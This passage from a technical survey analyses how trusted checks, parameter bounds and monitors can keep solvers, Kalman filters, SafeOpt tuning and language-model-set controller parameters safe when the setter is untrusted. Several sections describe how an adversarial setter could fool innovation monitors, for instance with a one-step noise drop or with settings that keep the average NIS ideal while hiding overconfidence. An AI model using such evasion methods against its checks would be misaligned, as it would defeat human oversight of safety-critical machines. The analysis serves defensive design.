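A solver offers a form of protection that a controller doesn't. Its answer is a finite list of numbers, and trusted code can test that list directly without knowing how the solver found it. For a convex quadratic program, x is optimal if some list of prices y meets these conditions:

- Ax stays within its limits;
- Px + q + Aᵀy = 0;
- a price is positive only if its constraint is at the upper limit, and negative only if it is at the lower limit.

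Neither ρ nor α appears in these conditions, so the test is valid even if an adversary chose every parameter. It takes a few multiplications, far less work than solving the problem. Stellato and colleagues used a test of this kind to compare solvers, counting an answer as a failure if it did not meet the tolerances, whatever the solver reported.

They left out the condition on the signs of the Lagrange multipliers because other solvers scale it differently and OSQP meets it automatically. A general check should include it. For example, minimising ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1, with multiplier y = 2. The pair x = 0 and y = 3 also obeys the limit and has a dual residual of zero, but y is positive even though x is below its limit, and the objective value is 4.5 instead of 2.

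Trusted code can similarly check a report that no solution exists. If the constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them is impossible. For example, adding x ≥ 2 and −x ≥ −1 gives 0 ≥ 1. OSQP returns the weights for such a sum, so a setter can't make a solvable problem pass as unsolvable, apart from errors within the tolerance.

The learned model must not be able to choose the solver's tolerance, since a loose enough tolerance accepts anything. The tolerance can also loosen automatically as the numbers in the problem grow. OSQP's default tolerance is 0.001 plus 0.001 times the largest value it compares. If one entry of Ax is 5,000, the solver accepts a violation of up to about 5 in every constraint, including one that keeps a robot a metre from a wall. OSQP can also apply its test to an internally rescaled version of the problem. A safety check should therefore use the original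 units and set an absolute tolerance for each constraint that matters.

### How much a small residual proves

The primal residual bounds how far the answer can fall outside its limits. Since z always stays within those limits, a primal residual of at most 0.001 means that no entry of Ax is more than 0.001 outside them. A designer who needs the original limits to hold exactly can tighten them by 0.001 beforehand.

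Passing the solver's residual test doesn't guarantee that an answer is close to the best one. For example, the minimum of −0.001x with x between 0 and 1,000 is at x = 1,000. If the starting guess is x = 0 with a dual variable of zero, the dual residual has a size of 0.001, so OSQP's default test accepts the guess, even though it is 1,000 away from the solution and its objective value is 1 too high. In general, the objective value exceeds the minimum by at most the size of the dual residual times the distance to the solution, plus the size of the primal residual times the size of the dual variables. The distance to the solution is unknown during the solve, but if every variable has known limits, trusted code can use the largest possible distance instead. In this example, that gives a bound of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which equals the actual gap.

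A safety filter mostly needs its constraints to hold, so a small primal residual may be enough. The stability proof for predictive control also requires the plan's objective value to fall from one step to the next, so the check should compare that value directly. For non-convex problems such as those of Zeng and colleagues, a solution may not be optimal even if both residuals are zero, because they can also be zero at a local minimum that isn't global.

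### Answers that come too late

If the solution fails the check, the controller has none it can use, and it may need one within milliseconds (10 milliseconds for a control loop that runs 100 times a second). None of the convergence theorems above limits the number of iterations, so the solver can miss every deadline even when the setter meets all the theorems' conditions.

In gradient descent, a setter that holds ηL at 0.001 needs about 6,900 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold, while ηL = 1 removes it in one step. For the lines that cross at 5.7 degrees, the theorem of Lin and colleagues applies once the program freezes α after 500 iterations. By then the error has grown 10,000-fold, and the solver needs about 2,400 more iterations to get back to where it started. The program could freeze α earlier, but the network would then lose its influence on slow problems, where there is most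 to gain. In three of the five families that Lin and colleagues tested with fixed ρ, the average run ended before iteration 500 anyway.

A trusted timer can limit the damage. Suppose the deadline allows 1,000 iterations and the solver never needs more than 600 with its default parameters on this kind of problem. The setter can then control the first 400. If no answer has passed the check by then, the solver must restart with the default parameters from its original guess, because the setter's last point could be very far from the solution. The 600 figure has to come from a proof or very thorough testing, and Stellato and colleagues warn that the number of iterations ADMM needs depends heavily on the problem. If nobody can establish such a figure, the controller needs a fallback that doesn't involve the solver, such as the rest of the previous plan in predictive control.

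With a second processor, the default solver can run alongside the learned one, and the controller can use whichever answer passes the check first. In the tests by Ichnowski and colleagues, running both would have solved the problem that RLQP failed on and the one that OSQP failed on, each in about a second or less.

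## Kalman filters with learned noise settings

Trusted code can check a solver's answer against the original problem, but an estimator's answer is harder to check because the true value, such as a drone's exact position, is unknown during operation. The most widely used estimator, the Kalman filter, therefore reports an estimate and the variance of its error, which is the average squared error. A planner or a safety filter can use the variance to decide how far to stay from obstacles. The Kalman filter calculates this variance from two noise settings, and engineers increasingly use a neural network to set them while the machine moves.

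### An estimate with its own error bar

Let x be the position of a robot along a line, in metres. Between readings, x drifts by a random amount with variance Q, the process noise. A sensor then reads x with a random error of variance R, the measurement noise. The filter stores an estimate and a variance p. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds Q to p, because the robot may have drifted.
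2. It calculates the gain K = p/(p + R).
3. It moves the estimate by K times the innovation, which is the difference between the new reading and the estimate.
4. It multiplies p by 1 − K, because the reading has reduced the uncertainty.

A high Q or a low R brings the gain close to 1, so the estimate follows the sensor. A low Q or a high R makes the estimate smoother but slower to react. For a state with several entries, Q, R and p become covariance matrices, which also record how different errors vary together.

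The filter calculates p from the settings alone, without using any readings, so p describes the real error only if the settings match the real noise.

### Why the estimate stays stable

Let e be the estimation error, and suppose for now that no new noise enters. Step 3 multiplies e by 1 − K and step 4 multiplies p by the same factor, so together they multiply e²/p by 1 − K. Step 1 raises p, which also lowers e²/p. The ratio therefore falls on each pass through the steps for any sequence of positive Q and R, so it is a Lyapunov function shared by all the settings. Unlike a new penalty in ADMM, new settings cannot raise this function, because the weight on e² is 1/p and p keeps its value when the settings change.

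For e itself to vanish, the gain must not fade to zero. The gain is always at least Qmin/(Qmin + Rmax), where Qmin is the lowest Q the setter may choose and Rmax is the highest R. If Q is at least 0.01 and R is at most 1, each reading removes at least about 1 per cent of the old error.

The lower limit on Q is essential. With Q = 0, the filter treats the robot as stationary and averages all its readings with equal weight. If the real Q and R are both 1, the filter reports an error variance of about 0.003 after 300 readings, while the true error variance is about 100 and still growing.

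Jazwinski's textbook theorem extends the stability result to linear systems with many state variables. *Kalman Gradient Descent* (2018) restates it, and *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) applies it to a filter whose Q changes over time. The theorem has two main conditions. Uniform observability means the readings over some fixed number of steps always determine the whole state. Uniform controllability means the assumed process noise reaches every part of the state, which a positive lower bound on Q ensures. *Asymptotic forecast uncertainty and the unstable subspace* (2017) explains that if Q and R also stay between fixed positive bounds, the reported covariance stays bounded.

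None of these conditions requires Q or R to be correct. Stability therefore holds for any sequence of Q and R values within the bounds, and the parameter check only has to enforce those bounds.

### Why the error bound does not survive

The accuracy theorem assumes much more. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (Kurt and Orguner, 2025) states the standard result that if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the filter's model matches the real system, the estimate has the lowest possible mean squared error and the reported covariance equals the true error covariance. If the model is mismatched, the reported covariance no longer represents the actual error.

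In the table below, the true values of Q and R are both 1, and the setter's values for them stay constant. If the settings were correct, 0.3 per cent of errors would exceed three times the standard deviation the filter reports, a common safety margin.

| Assumed Q | Assumed R | Gain | Reported variance | True variance | Errors beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.3% |
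| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 4.57 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.618 | 0.006 | 0.618 | 76% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.095 | 9.51 | 4.57 | under 0.01% |

With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the filter is stable, but its reported variance is too small by a factor of 48. A robot that stops when its estimated distance from a wall equals the three-sigma margin would stop at an estimated 2.36 m with correct settings, but at 0.93 m with these. The true standard deviation of the estimation error with these settings is 2.14 m, so about one time in three the robot has already hit the wall. A three-sigma margin based on that standard deviation would be 6.4 m.

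When Q and R are both set to 0.01, the estimates are as good as they can be, because the long-run gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. But the reported variance is a hundredth of the true variance, an error that testing only the accuracy of the estimates would not reveal.

*Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances* (Lyu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this split for constant settings. The conditions that make the reported covariance converge also make the true one converge, though usually to a different value. The paper bounds the gap between the two, but the bound depends on how wrong Q and R are, which an engineer with an untrusted setter doesn't know.

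### Networks that set the noise

Engineers want adaptive settings because no constant Q suits every situation. *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) shows that a larger Q removes a bias faster but increases the error in steady operation. In the random walk with R = 1, the filter takes about 23 readings to remove nine tenths of a sudden error with Q = 0.01, and three with Q = 1.

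*AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning* (Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel, 2019) describes an early filter with learned noise settings. The filter tracks a car using only accelerometers and gyroscopes. To limit drift, it also receives artificial readings of zero for the car's sideways and vertical speed. These readings are nearly correct on a straight road but less accurate in a bend, so a small network uses recent sensor data to set the noise parameter R for each of them, from one-thousandth to 1,000 times its initial value. Over seven recorded drives, the position drifted by an average of 1.10 per cent of the distance travelled, compared with 1.17 per cent for a method that used stereo cameras. On a motorway, adapting R cut the drift from 1.94 to 1.11 per cent.

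Brossard and colleagues trained the network only to improve the position estimate, and they warn that its variances may differ widely from the real ones. In a motorway bend, the network raised one variance about a hundredfold, well above any plausible uncertainty in the car's speed. This improved the estimate because the filter then ignored a misleading reading. But it also means the filter's reported variance needs separate testing before anyone uses it as a safety margin.

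In recent designs, networks set more of the noise parameters. *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses one network for Q and another for R, and blends their outputs with constant covariances. This blend can provide the lower bound that the stability theorem needs if the constant covariances always keep some weight. In *Neural Aided Adaptive Innovation-Based Invariant Kalman Filter* (2026), a network sets the process noise of the gyroscopes and accelerometers, but the noise of their slowly changing biases stays fixed.

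Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, try to make the estimate accurate and the reported covariance consistent with the actual errors. One network sets the noise covariances Q and R at every step, and its output layer keeps each variance between 0.1 and 50 times a baseline. Another network adds a limited correction to the gain. Training penalises wrong variances as well as wrong estimates.

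Ko and Shafieezadeh tested the filter on 11 recorded drone flights of about 27 seconds, each time training on ten flights and testing on the remaining one. The networks reduced the average position error from 0.55 to 0.43 m. To assess the covariance, they used the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which is the squared error divided by the reported variance. Averaged over the state variables, it should be 1. In the random walk with Q = 0.01 and R = 1, it would be 48.

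| | Fixed settings | Learned settings | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NEES per state variable | 20.34 | 1.82 | 1 |
| True state inside the 95% region | 2.8% | 91.2% | 95% |
| True state inside the 99% region | 4.4% | 96.3% | 99% |

This large improvement shows that fixed settings can be far worse than learned ones. But the true state still fell outside the 99 per cent region almost four times as often as it should have. The result also assumes that no one has tampered with the network. If the baseline were exactly right, a tampered network could stay within its permitted range and still reduce both Q and R to a tenth of their correct values, which would make the reported variance ten times too small.

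Neither Brossard and colleagues nor Ko and Shafieezadeh prove that their filters are stable or consistent (that the reported covariance matches the real error). The classical theorem would not cover the position estimate in either test, because both filters receive readings of speed but none of position. The observability condition therefore fails, and position errors accumulate regardless of the network's output.

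A proof is possible for some simpler rules. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026) uses a fixed formula to raise R when a reading is surprising. It proves that the average reported covariance stays bounded if the mean squared innovation does. This is a strong assumption because large estimation errors also produce large innovations.

### Networks that set more than the noise

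The stability argument holds only if the filter calculates its own gain K from Q and R, which keeps K between 0 and 1 in the random walk. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes KalmanNet, an older design in which a network outputs the gain directly, without needing a covariance. If the network output a gain above 2, each reading would increase the error, as in the cruise control.

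Ko and Shafieezadeh compared KalmanNet with their own filter on a simulated radar in which a tenth of the readings contained large errors. On clean readings, KalmanNet's average position error was 53 m, compared with 90 m for a filter with fixed settings. On the bad readings, KalmanNet's error was 355 m, the same as the raw radar's, because it followed those readings almost exactly. The fixed filter's error was 115 m, and Ko and Shafieezadeh's filter's was 93 m.

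In *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026), a network sets both the process noise and the transition matrix, which predicts the next state from the current one. If the matrix is wrong, the estimation error depends on the state itself. For instance, if the matrix wrongly shrinks a robot's x coordinate by 10 per cent per step, then at x = 100 m each prediction adds 10 m of error before the correction. Bounds on the noise covariances Q and R don't limit this error.

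### What innovation tests can detect

Calculating the NEES requires the true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers run many simulations, average the NEES at each time step and compare the average with limits from the chi-squared distribution. An average above the upper limit means the filter is overconfident, and one below the lower limit means it is too cautious.

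During operation, a monitor can instead use the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which is the squared innovation divided by the variance the filter predicts for it. With correct settings and one sensor, the NIS averages 1. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1 in the random walk, it averages 5.9 in the long run, so a monitor would soon raise an alarm.

However, the alarm comes only after the filter's reported variance has become far too small. Suppose the monitor adds up the last ten values and raises the alarm when the total exceeds 23.2, which happens 1 per cent of the time with a correct filter. If the setter switches Q from 1 to 0.01, the expected total passes this limit at the eighth reading. By then, the filter reports a variance of 0.13, but the true variance is 2.48, about 19 times as large.

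An adversary can act faster by setting R to 0.01 for a single step. The reported variance then drops to about 0.01 while the true variance is 0.99. The NIS on that step averages only 1.6, far too low to notice in one reading. Correct settings at the next step remove most of the discrepancy, but a planner may already have used a margin based on the false variance.

The setter can also make the filter overconfident while keeping the average NIS at its ideal value of 1. With Q = 0.059 and R = 5.94, the filter predicts the size of the innovations correctly, but it reports an error variance of 0.57, an eighth of the true 4.57. A monitor can catch this by checking whether successive innovations are correlated. They should be uncorrelated, but here the correlation is 0.75 because the estimate lags behind the robot and the sensor readings keep falling on the same side of the estimate. Estimating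 a correlation also takes many readings.

Innovation tests cannot detect errors that don't affect the readings. In the drone flights and the car drives, the filters compared predicted and measured speeds, so an error in position alone would not change any innovation.

### Overstating the noise on purpose

Aviation engineers accept a larger reported variance in exchange for one that is never too small. Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger (2021), in *Overbounding the effect of uncertain Gauss-Markov noise in Kalman filtering*, set out the argument. Let d be the reported variance minus the true one. In the random walk, each step turns d into

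(1 − K)²(d + excess in Q) + K²(excess in R),

where the excess is the assumed value minus the real one. If d starts at zero or above and neither excess is negative, d can never become negative, whatever the gain. The last two rows of the table are examples.

A parameter check can use this result by raising any proposed Q or R that is below a trusted upper limit on the real noise to that limit. When Q and R are matrices, comparing individual variances is not enough. Trusted code can simply start from the limit and let the network add only a matrix that cannot reduce the variance in any direction.

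This check takes away much of the network's usefulness, because it can no longer lower R when a sensor is working well. An alternative is to let the network choose Q and R within the stability bounds, and have trusted code calculate the variance separately:

new variance = (1 − K)²(old variance + Q limit) + K²(R limit).

K is the gain the filter actually used. With both limits at 1 and the network choosing Q = 0.01, the formula gives an error variance of 4.57, the true value, instead of 0.095. The estimate is still poor, but the robot now keeps a safe distance.

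Both methods need valid limits, which are harder to find when noise is correlated over time. Langel and colleagues consider a vehicle whose position sensor has errors that persist for between 10 and 100 seconds. Even a filter that assumes the longest time always underestimates the error in the vehicle's speed if the true time is 50 seconds. They correct this by assuming 100 seconds and multiplying the variance by the ratio of the longest to the shortest time, which is ten here.

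*High-Integrity Modeling of Nonstationary Noise Processes for GNSS/INS Integration* (2026) derives such limits from recorded data for aircraft navigation, where the permitted risk of an undetected dangerous error is one in ten million or lower. Its guarantee covers only conditions like those in the data. The paper treats the rapid change in a satellite signal's delay during a severe storm as a fault that a monitor must detect.

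Overstated noise can weaken that monitor. In the random walk, a sensor fault that produces an innovation of 10 m gives an NIS of 38 with correct settings, but with R = 100 it gives 0.9, which looks normal. *The Effect of Uncertain Covariance on a Chi-Square Integrity Monitor* (2013) therefore uses both a lower and an upper bound on the real covariance.

### A setter that sees the reading

The proof for overstated noise averages over all the random errors that could occur with a given sequence of gains. It doesn't cover gains that depend on those errors. Ko and Shafieezadeh's network produces such gains because the current innovation is one of the inputs it uses to set R. They acknowledge that their covariance formula leaves out the corrected gain's dependence on the innovation.

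Even a sensible rule can break the bound this way. Suppose the setter uses the correct values, Q = R = 1, but raises R to 100 whenever the innovation is larger than its usual standard deviation. This resembles a common defence against faulty readings, and it never understates the noise. But many large innovations occur because the robot has moved, and the filter then leaves that movement out of its estimate. The first time the rule takes effect, the filter reports a variance of 1.59, while the average squared error in such cases is 3.01. The separate calculation by trusted code fails in the same way.

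Stability is unaffected, because e²/p falls for every sequence of settings, including one that depends on the readings. An error bound can have the same strength if the noise has a hard limit. If neither the drift nor the sensor error ever exceeds 3 m, trusted code can update a worst-case error E at each step as

new E = (1 − K)(old E + 3) + 3K.

This holds whatever data the setter was trained on, but E is much larger than a three-sigma margin. At a constant gain K, E settles at 3/K, which is 4.9 m with the correct settings and 31.5 m with Q = 0.01 and R = 1. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so the designer must also show that drifts and sensor errors above 3 m are rare enough to accept.

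## Safe Bayesian optimisation of controller parameters

In the cases so far, the setter had no guarantee, so the component or a parameter check had to provide one. Some tuning programs have proofs about the settings they choose. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It tunes a controller by running it on the real machine, and needs no model of that machine. Under its theorem, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting. However, the proof depends on numbers that the user must enter before the first trial, and one of them is very hard to know.

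SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible. Zarrouki and colleagues used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to build their catalogue of weights in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but on a real machine the search itself has to be safe.

### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

The unknown function gives each parameter setting a score for a whole trial, such as how closely a drone followed its path or how far it stayed from an obstacle. A setting is safe if its score is at least some limit h. SafeOpt describes the function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. For every untested setting, the model gives a mean, which is its best estimate of the score, and a standard deviation. The program then works as follows:

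1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. The program fits the Gaussian process to the results of all trials so far.
3. For each candidate setting, it forms the interval mean ± β·standard deviation.
4. It counts a candidate as safe if the lower end of its interval is at least h.
5. Among the safe candidates, it picks out those that could be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set if they scored well. It tries the one with the widest interval and returns to step 2.

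The original version also uses a limit on how fast the score can change between settings. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, prove that the program is still safe without this limit.

Suppose a controller has one gain, the limit is a score of 0, and a gain of 0.5 has scored 1 in a trial without noise. In the model, every gain starts with a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of two gains a distance d apart have the correlation c = e^(−d²/(2·0.1²)). The length scale, 0.1, sets how far one result carries over to other gains. After the trial, an untested gain at a distance d from 0.5 has a mean of c and a standard deviation of √(1 − c²).

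For a gain of 0.54, the mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.38. SafeOpt may try this gain with β = 2, where the lower end of the interval is 0.15, but not with β = 10, where it is −2.9. β = 2 allows gains from about 0.453 to 0.547, while β = 10 allows only those from 0.49 to 0.51.

### The theorem and the number B

The theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues prove uses

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

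where σ is the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most information that the trials so far could have given about the function, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its roughness. If B is valid and the initial settings really are safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ every setting that SafeOpt tries is safe. The proof is short once β is in place. This β makes all the intervals contain the true scores at once, for every setting and every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the lower end of an interval is above the limit, the true score must be too.

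The norm is larger when the score changes a lot over a short distance. In the example, a curve that scores 1 at one gain and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the gains are far apart, 2.3 if they are 0.1 apart and 5.1 if they are 0.04 apart. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that β equals B when there is no noise. An engineer who sets β = 2 is therefore assuming a norm of at most 2. If the true norm is 10, the curve can score 1 at a gain of 0.5 and −2.9 at 0.54, and β = 2 would let the program try the gain of 0.54.

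The theorem holds for any function within the bound B, even one an adversary has chosen. Safety also doesn't depend on which of the safe candidates the program picks. An untrusted model could therefore perform step 5, with the first four steps used to check its parameters. But the model must have no influence over B, the length scale or the assumed noise, because those settings determine which parameters pass the check.

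### Constants in place of the proved β

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 this way. In each trial, the drone kept one pair of gains for five seconds while it moved to a target a metre away. After 30 trials it responded quickly and smoothly, and no trial broke the safety limit. However, they used β = 2 instead of the value in the theorem. They explain that a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. Even if the model were exactly right, a pair of gains that only just passes with β = 2 would have a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials at that risk would have an even chance of at least one failure, although SafeOpt tries many pairs that are well inside the limit.

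In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of had made a similar substitution, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not cover a program with such a constant. To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and set the safety limit so that part of each function was unsafe. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function, with new noise each time and 20 trials per run.

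They also tested a version called Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from B using a proved formula. The formula replaces γ, which is hard to compute, with a quantity that the program can calculate from the trials it has made. The accepted probability of failure was 1 per cent.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
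| Real-β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Real-β, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

With the correct B, there was no unsafe trial in a million runs. The theorem's limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate applies to each function separately. With B at a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate was below 1 per cent, but the worst function's rate was 13 times the limit.

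These tests show that a constant β can fail badly even when the rest of the model is right. They used random curves, not controllers, so the failure rates don't measure how often a real tuning run would fail. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as engineers use it in practice, searches cautiously but doesn't guarantee hard safety limits.

Setting B very high does not solve the problem, because the intervals become so wide that the program may have no parameters it is allowed to try. This happened in two thirds of the runs when B was twice the true norm (last column of the table).

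Even a correct B does not ensure safety if another setting is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, unsafe trials appeared again. In the one-gain example with β = 10, a length scale of 0.4 instead of 0.1 would admit gains up to almost 0.54.

### Why B is hard to know

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many mathematical formulas for the norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a number for B. Some require exact values of the unknown function. Others give only lower bounds, or help interpret the norm without giving a figure. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this conclusion for control engineers, and add that it is usually harmless to assume the norm is finite, but difficult to put a number on it.

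This problem is worse for controllers because their performance can collapse within a small range of gains. For the simple cruise control, let the score be 1 minus the fraction of the speed gap that remains after 50 corrections. A gain of 1.9 scores 0.99 and a gain of 2.1 scores about −116. An engineer choosing B would have to know how sharp this collapse is before running any trial near it.

### A limit on slope instead

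Fiedler and colleagues propose to take B out of the safety argument. Their Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) assumes two other numbers: L, the most that the score can change per unit of the parameter, and E, the largest possible measurement error. If a trial has measured a score y, the program may try any setting at a distance d for which

y − E − L·d ≥ h.

If the measured score at a tested setting is y, with an error of at most E, the true score is at least y − E. Moving a distance d from that setting lowers the true score by at most L·d, so the new setting is safe if y − E − L·d is at least the safety threshold h. With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 20 and h = 0, the program may move the gain by up to 0.045.

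This guarantee has no failure probability. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but not to determine which settings are safe. An untrusted model could therefore choose β or replace the Gaussian process without making the search unsafe, though it might make it less efficient. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials and failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of runs. It also found better settings on average than Real-β-SafeOpt did with the correct B. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it would explore poorly on some functions.

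In these tests, the program received a value of L calculated from the true function, plus 10 per cent. An engineer with a real machine does not know the true function. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are also usually unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest taking L from physics or a detailed simulation. That is at least possible, because L is simply a measure of how much worse the machine can perform if the gain changes by a given amount.

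A single L for the whole range can still be too large to be useful. In the cruise-control example, the score changes by about 0.3 per unit of gain near 1.9 and by 5,300 near 2.1. With L = 5,300, LoSBO could move the gain less than 0.0002 from 1.9. But if the score is continuous, L has to bound the slope only where the controller is safe, because the score must reach the limit before it can fall below it. The score reaches its limit of 0 at a gain of 2, and the slope up to there is at most 50, which allows a step of almost 0.02.

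SafeOpt's and LoSBO's theorems both concern the score without noise. Sensor noise can make a safe setting look unsafe, which is only a false alarm, but gusts of wind can actually bring a drone with a "safe" setting too close to an obstacle. Setting E to twice the largest error, as Fiedler and colleagues did in their tests to avoid false alarms, prevents both problems for newly approved settings.

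### Estimating the norm from trials

Another response keeps B but calculates it from data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that fit the results so far and computes the norm of each. It sets B to at least the average of these norms plus a margin for having drawn only finitely many functions. In one example with a true norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 after five trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

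The theorem guarantees that B is high enough with a chosen probability, assuming that the true function's norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The paper acknowledges that some functions violate this assumption, especially very rough ones when there are few trials and the random functions are too tame. It proves only the bound on the norm and leaves to later work a proof that the whole search is safe.

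Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025 under a different assumption. They assume that, given the trials so far, the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The true norm is then unlikely to exceed nearly all of the others, so the program can set B to one of the largest norms in the sample after discarding some outliers. With the values used in their experiments, the theorem gives 99 per cent confidence that all trials are safe with a probability of at least 89.1 per cent. This is a much weaker guarantee than the 99 per cent for Real-β-SafeOpt when B is correct.

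The new method's estimate of B was too low for two of 200 random test functions. In another test, on a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and missed the best setting with B = 25. The new method found the best setting without an unsafe trial. It also tuned two gains of a real balancing pendulum in 30 trials without a failure. The pendulum is only one machine, but it is the more informative test of the assumption, because the test functions came from the same kind of random construction that the method uses to estimate B.

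Data alone cannot determine B. After the first trial in the one-gain example, a gentle curve and one that plunges at 0.54 fit the result equally well, so any estimate of B will be the same for both. The assumption about random functions rules out the plunge. Tokmak and colleagues concede that a real machine has one fixed function, not one drawn at random, and that their assumption is a prior belief about it. But they argue that a guessed B is also a prior belief, and one that never improves with data.

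### Accepting some unsafe trials

Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the function, but they allow a chosen share of trials to be unsafe. Their method uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of the intervals according to how often they have failed. It needs some initial settings that are safe, and its basic form also needs noise-free measurements of the safety score. Under these conditions, the share of unsafe trials never exceeds the target, whatever the function.

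Suppose the target is 10 per cent of 100 trials. With one natural choice of the method's settings, β starts at zero, so the program has no safety margin. If the first trial is unsafe, β rises to 1.75. If the second is unsafe too, β becomes infinite, and the program uses only the initial safe settings for the next 11 trials. Safe trials gradually lower β again. If measurements are noisy, the method also needs a known limit on how likely the noise is to make an unsafe setting look safe. The guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability.

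A method that allows a few unsafe trials suits a heating system that may leave a room too cold on some test days, but not a drone that would not survive its first crash. Without any assumption about the function, the only way to rule out unsafe trials entirely is to stay with the initial settings.

### One setting per trial

All these methods give each parameter setting a single score. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe describe an evaluation as running the closed loop with a given setting for a certain time. The certificate is therefore a fixed-parameter guarantee that covers only the length of a trial. For example, a slowly growing oscillation may hardly affect the score of a five-second flight.

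The two settings from the first section that are harmless alone but destructive when alternated would pass easily. If the score depends on the size of the state after 20 steps, both get the best possible score. Even a perfect B would not reveal the danger, because B describes how the score varies between constant settings, and in an alternating run the setting changes.

Berkenkamp and colleagues extend SafeOpt to account for external conditions, such as a drone's speed. The extended theorem holds whatever order the conditions occur in, provided that at least one safe setting is already known for each condition that occurs. But the condition and the setting stay fixed during each trial, so the theorem doesn't cover a drone that changes its gains as it accelerates.

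SafeOpt can cover such changes by tuning the rule that makes them. If the gain is a + b·speed, SafeOpt can treat a and b as the parameters and hold them constant while the gain varies during the flight. The score then includes the effect of those variations, but only for flights like the ones in the trials. It does not measure the effect of an untrusted model that changes the gain by some other rule.

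For such a model, a parameter check can make normal operation resemble a series of trials. The check holds each approved setting for exactly the length of a trial and accepts a new one only when the machine is back in the range of starting conditions that the trials covered. If the machine is outside that range when that time ends, a trusted backup controller has to return it there.

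## Language models that set controller parameters

SafeOpt has to run the machine many times before it finds good settings. A language model can propose settings at once, from a written description of the machine, its recent behaviour and the operator's wishes. It is too slow to control most machines directly, because an answer takes seconds and a drone's motors need a new command every few milliseconds. Engineers therefore let it set the parameters of a conventional controller. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey this arrangement, which works as follows:

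1. The language model receives recent measurements, event logs and instructions, and returns gains, cost weights, limits or targets.
2. The fast controller adopts these values and holds them until the next answer arrives, seconds or minutes later.
3. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the values it has.

A controller that runs 100 times a second and receives an answer every ten seconds uses each answer for 1,000 steps.

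### Tuning before use

Engineers also use language models to tune a controller before it goes into service. The parameters then stay constant in operation, so a guarantee that assumes fixed parameters is enough.

In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) had language models propose PID gains for 200 simulated processes. A proposal succeeded if the output settled within 5 per cent of its target, overshot by less than 15 per cent and had a final error below 1 per cent. If it failed, the model received a description of how the process had responded and tried again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash eventually succeeded in 75 to 89 per cent of cases and Qwen3.7-Plus in 77 to 79 per cent. A far smaller model that the team trained for this task succeeded on the first attempt in 94.0 per cent of cases.

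During part of that training, gains that failed the Routh–Hurwitz test received the lowest possible reward. This makes unstable proposals rarer but doesn't rule them out, and the final evaluation relies on simulation. An engineer who wants a proof can run the test on the model's final gains. If they pass, the guarantee would cover those fixed gains on an approximate model of the process, because the test requires approximating the delay.

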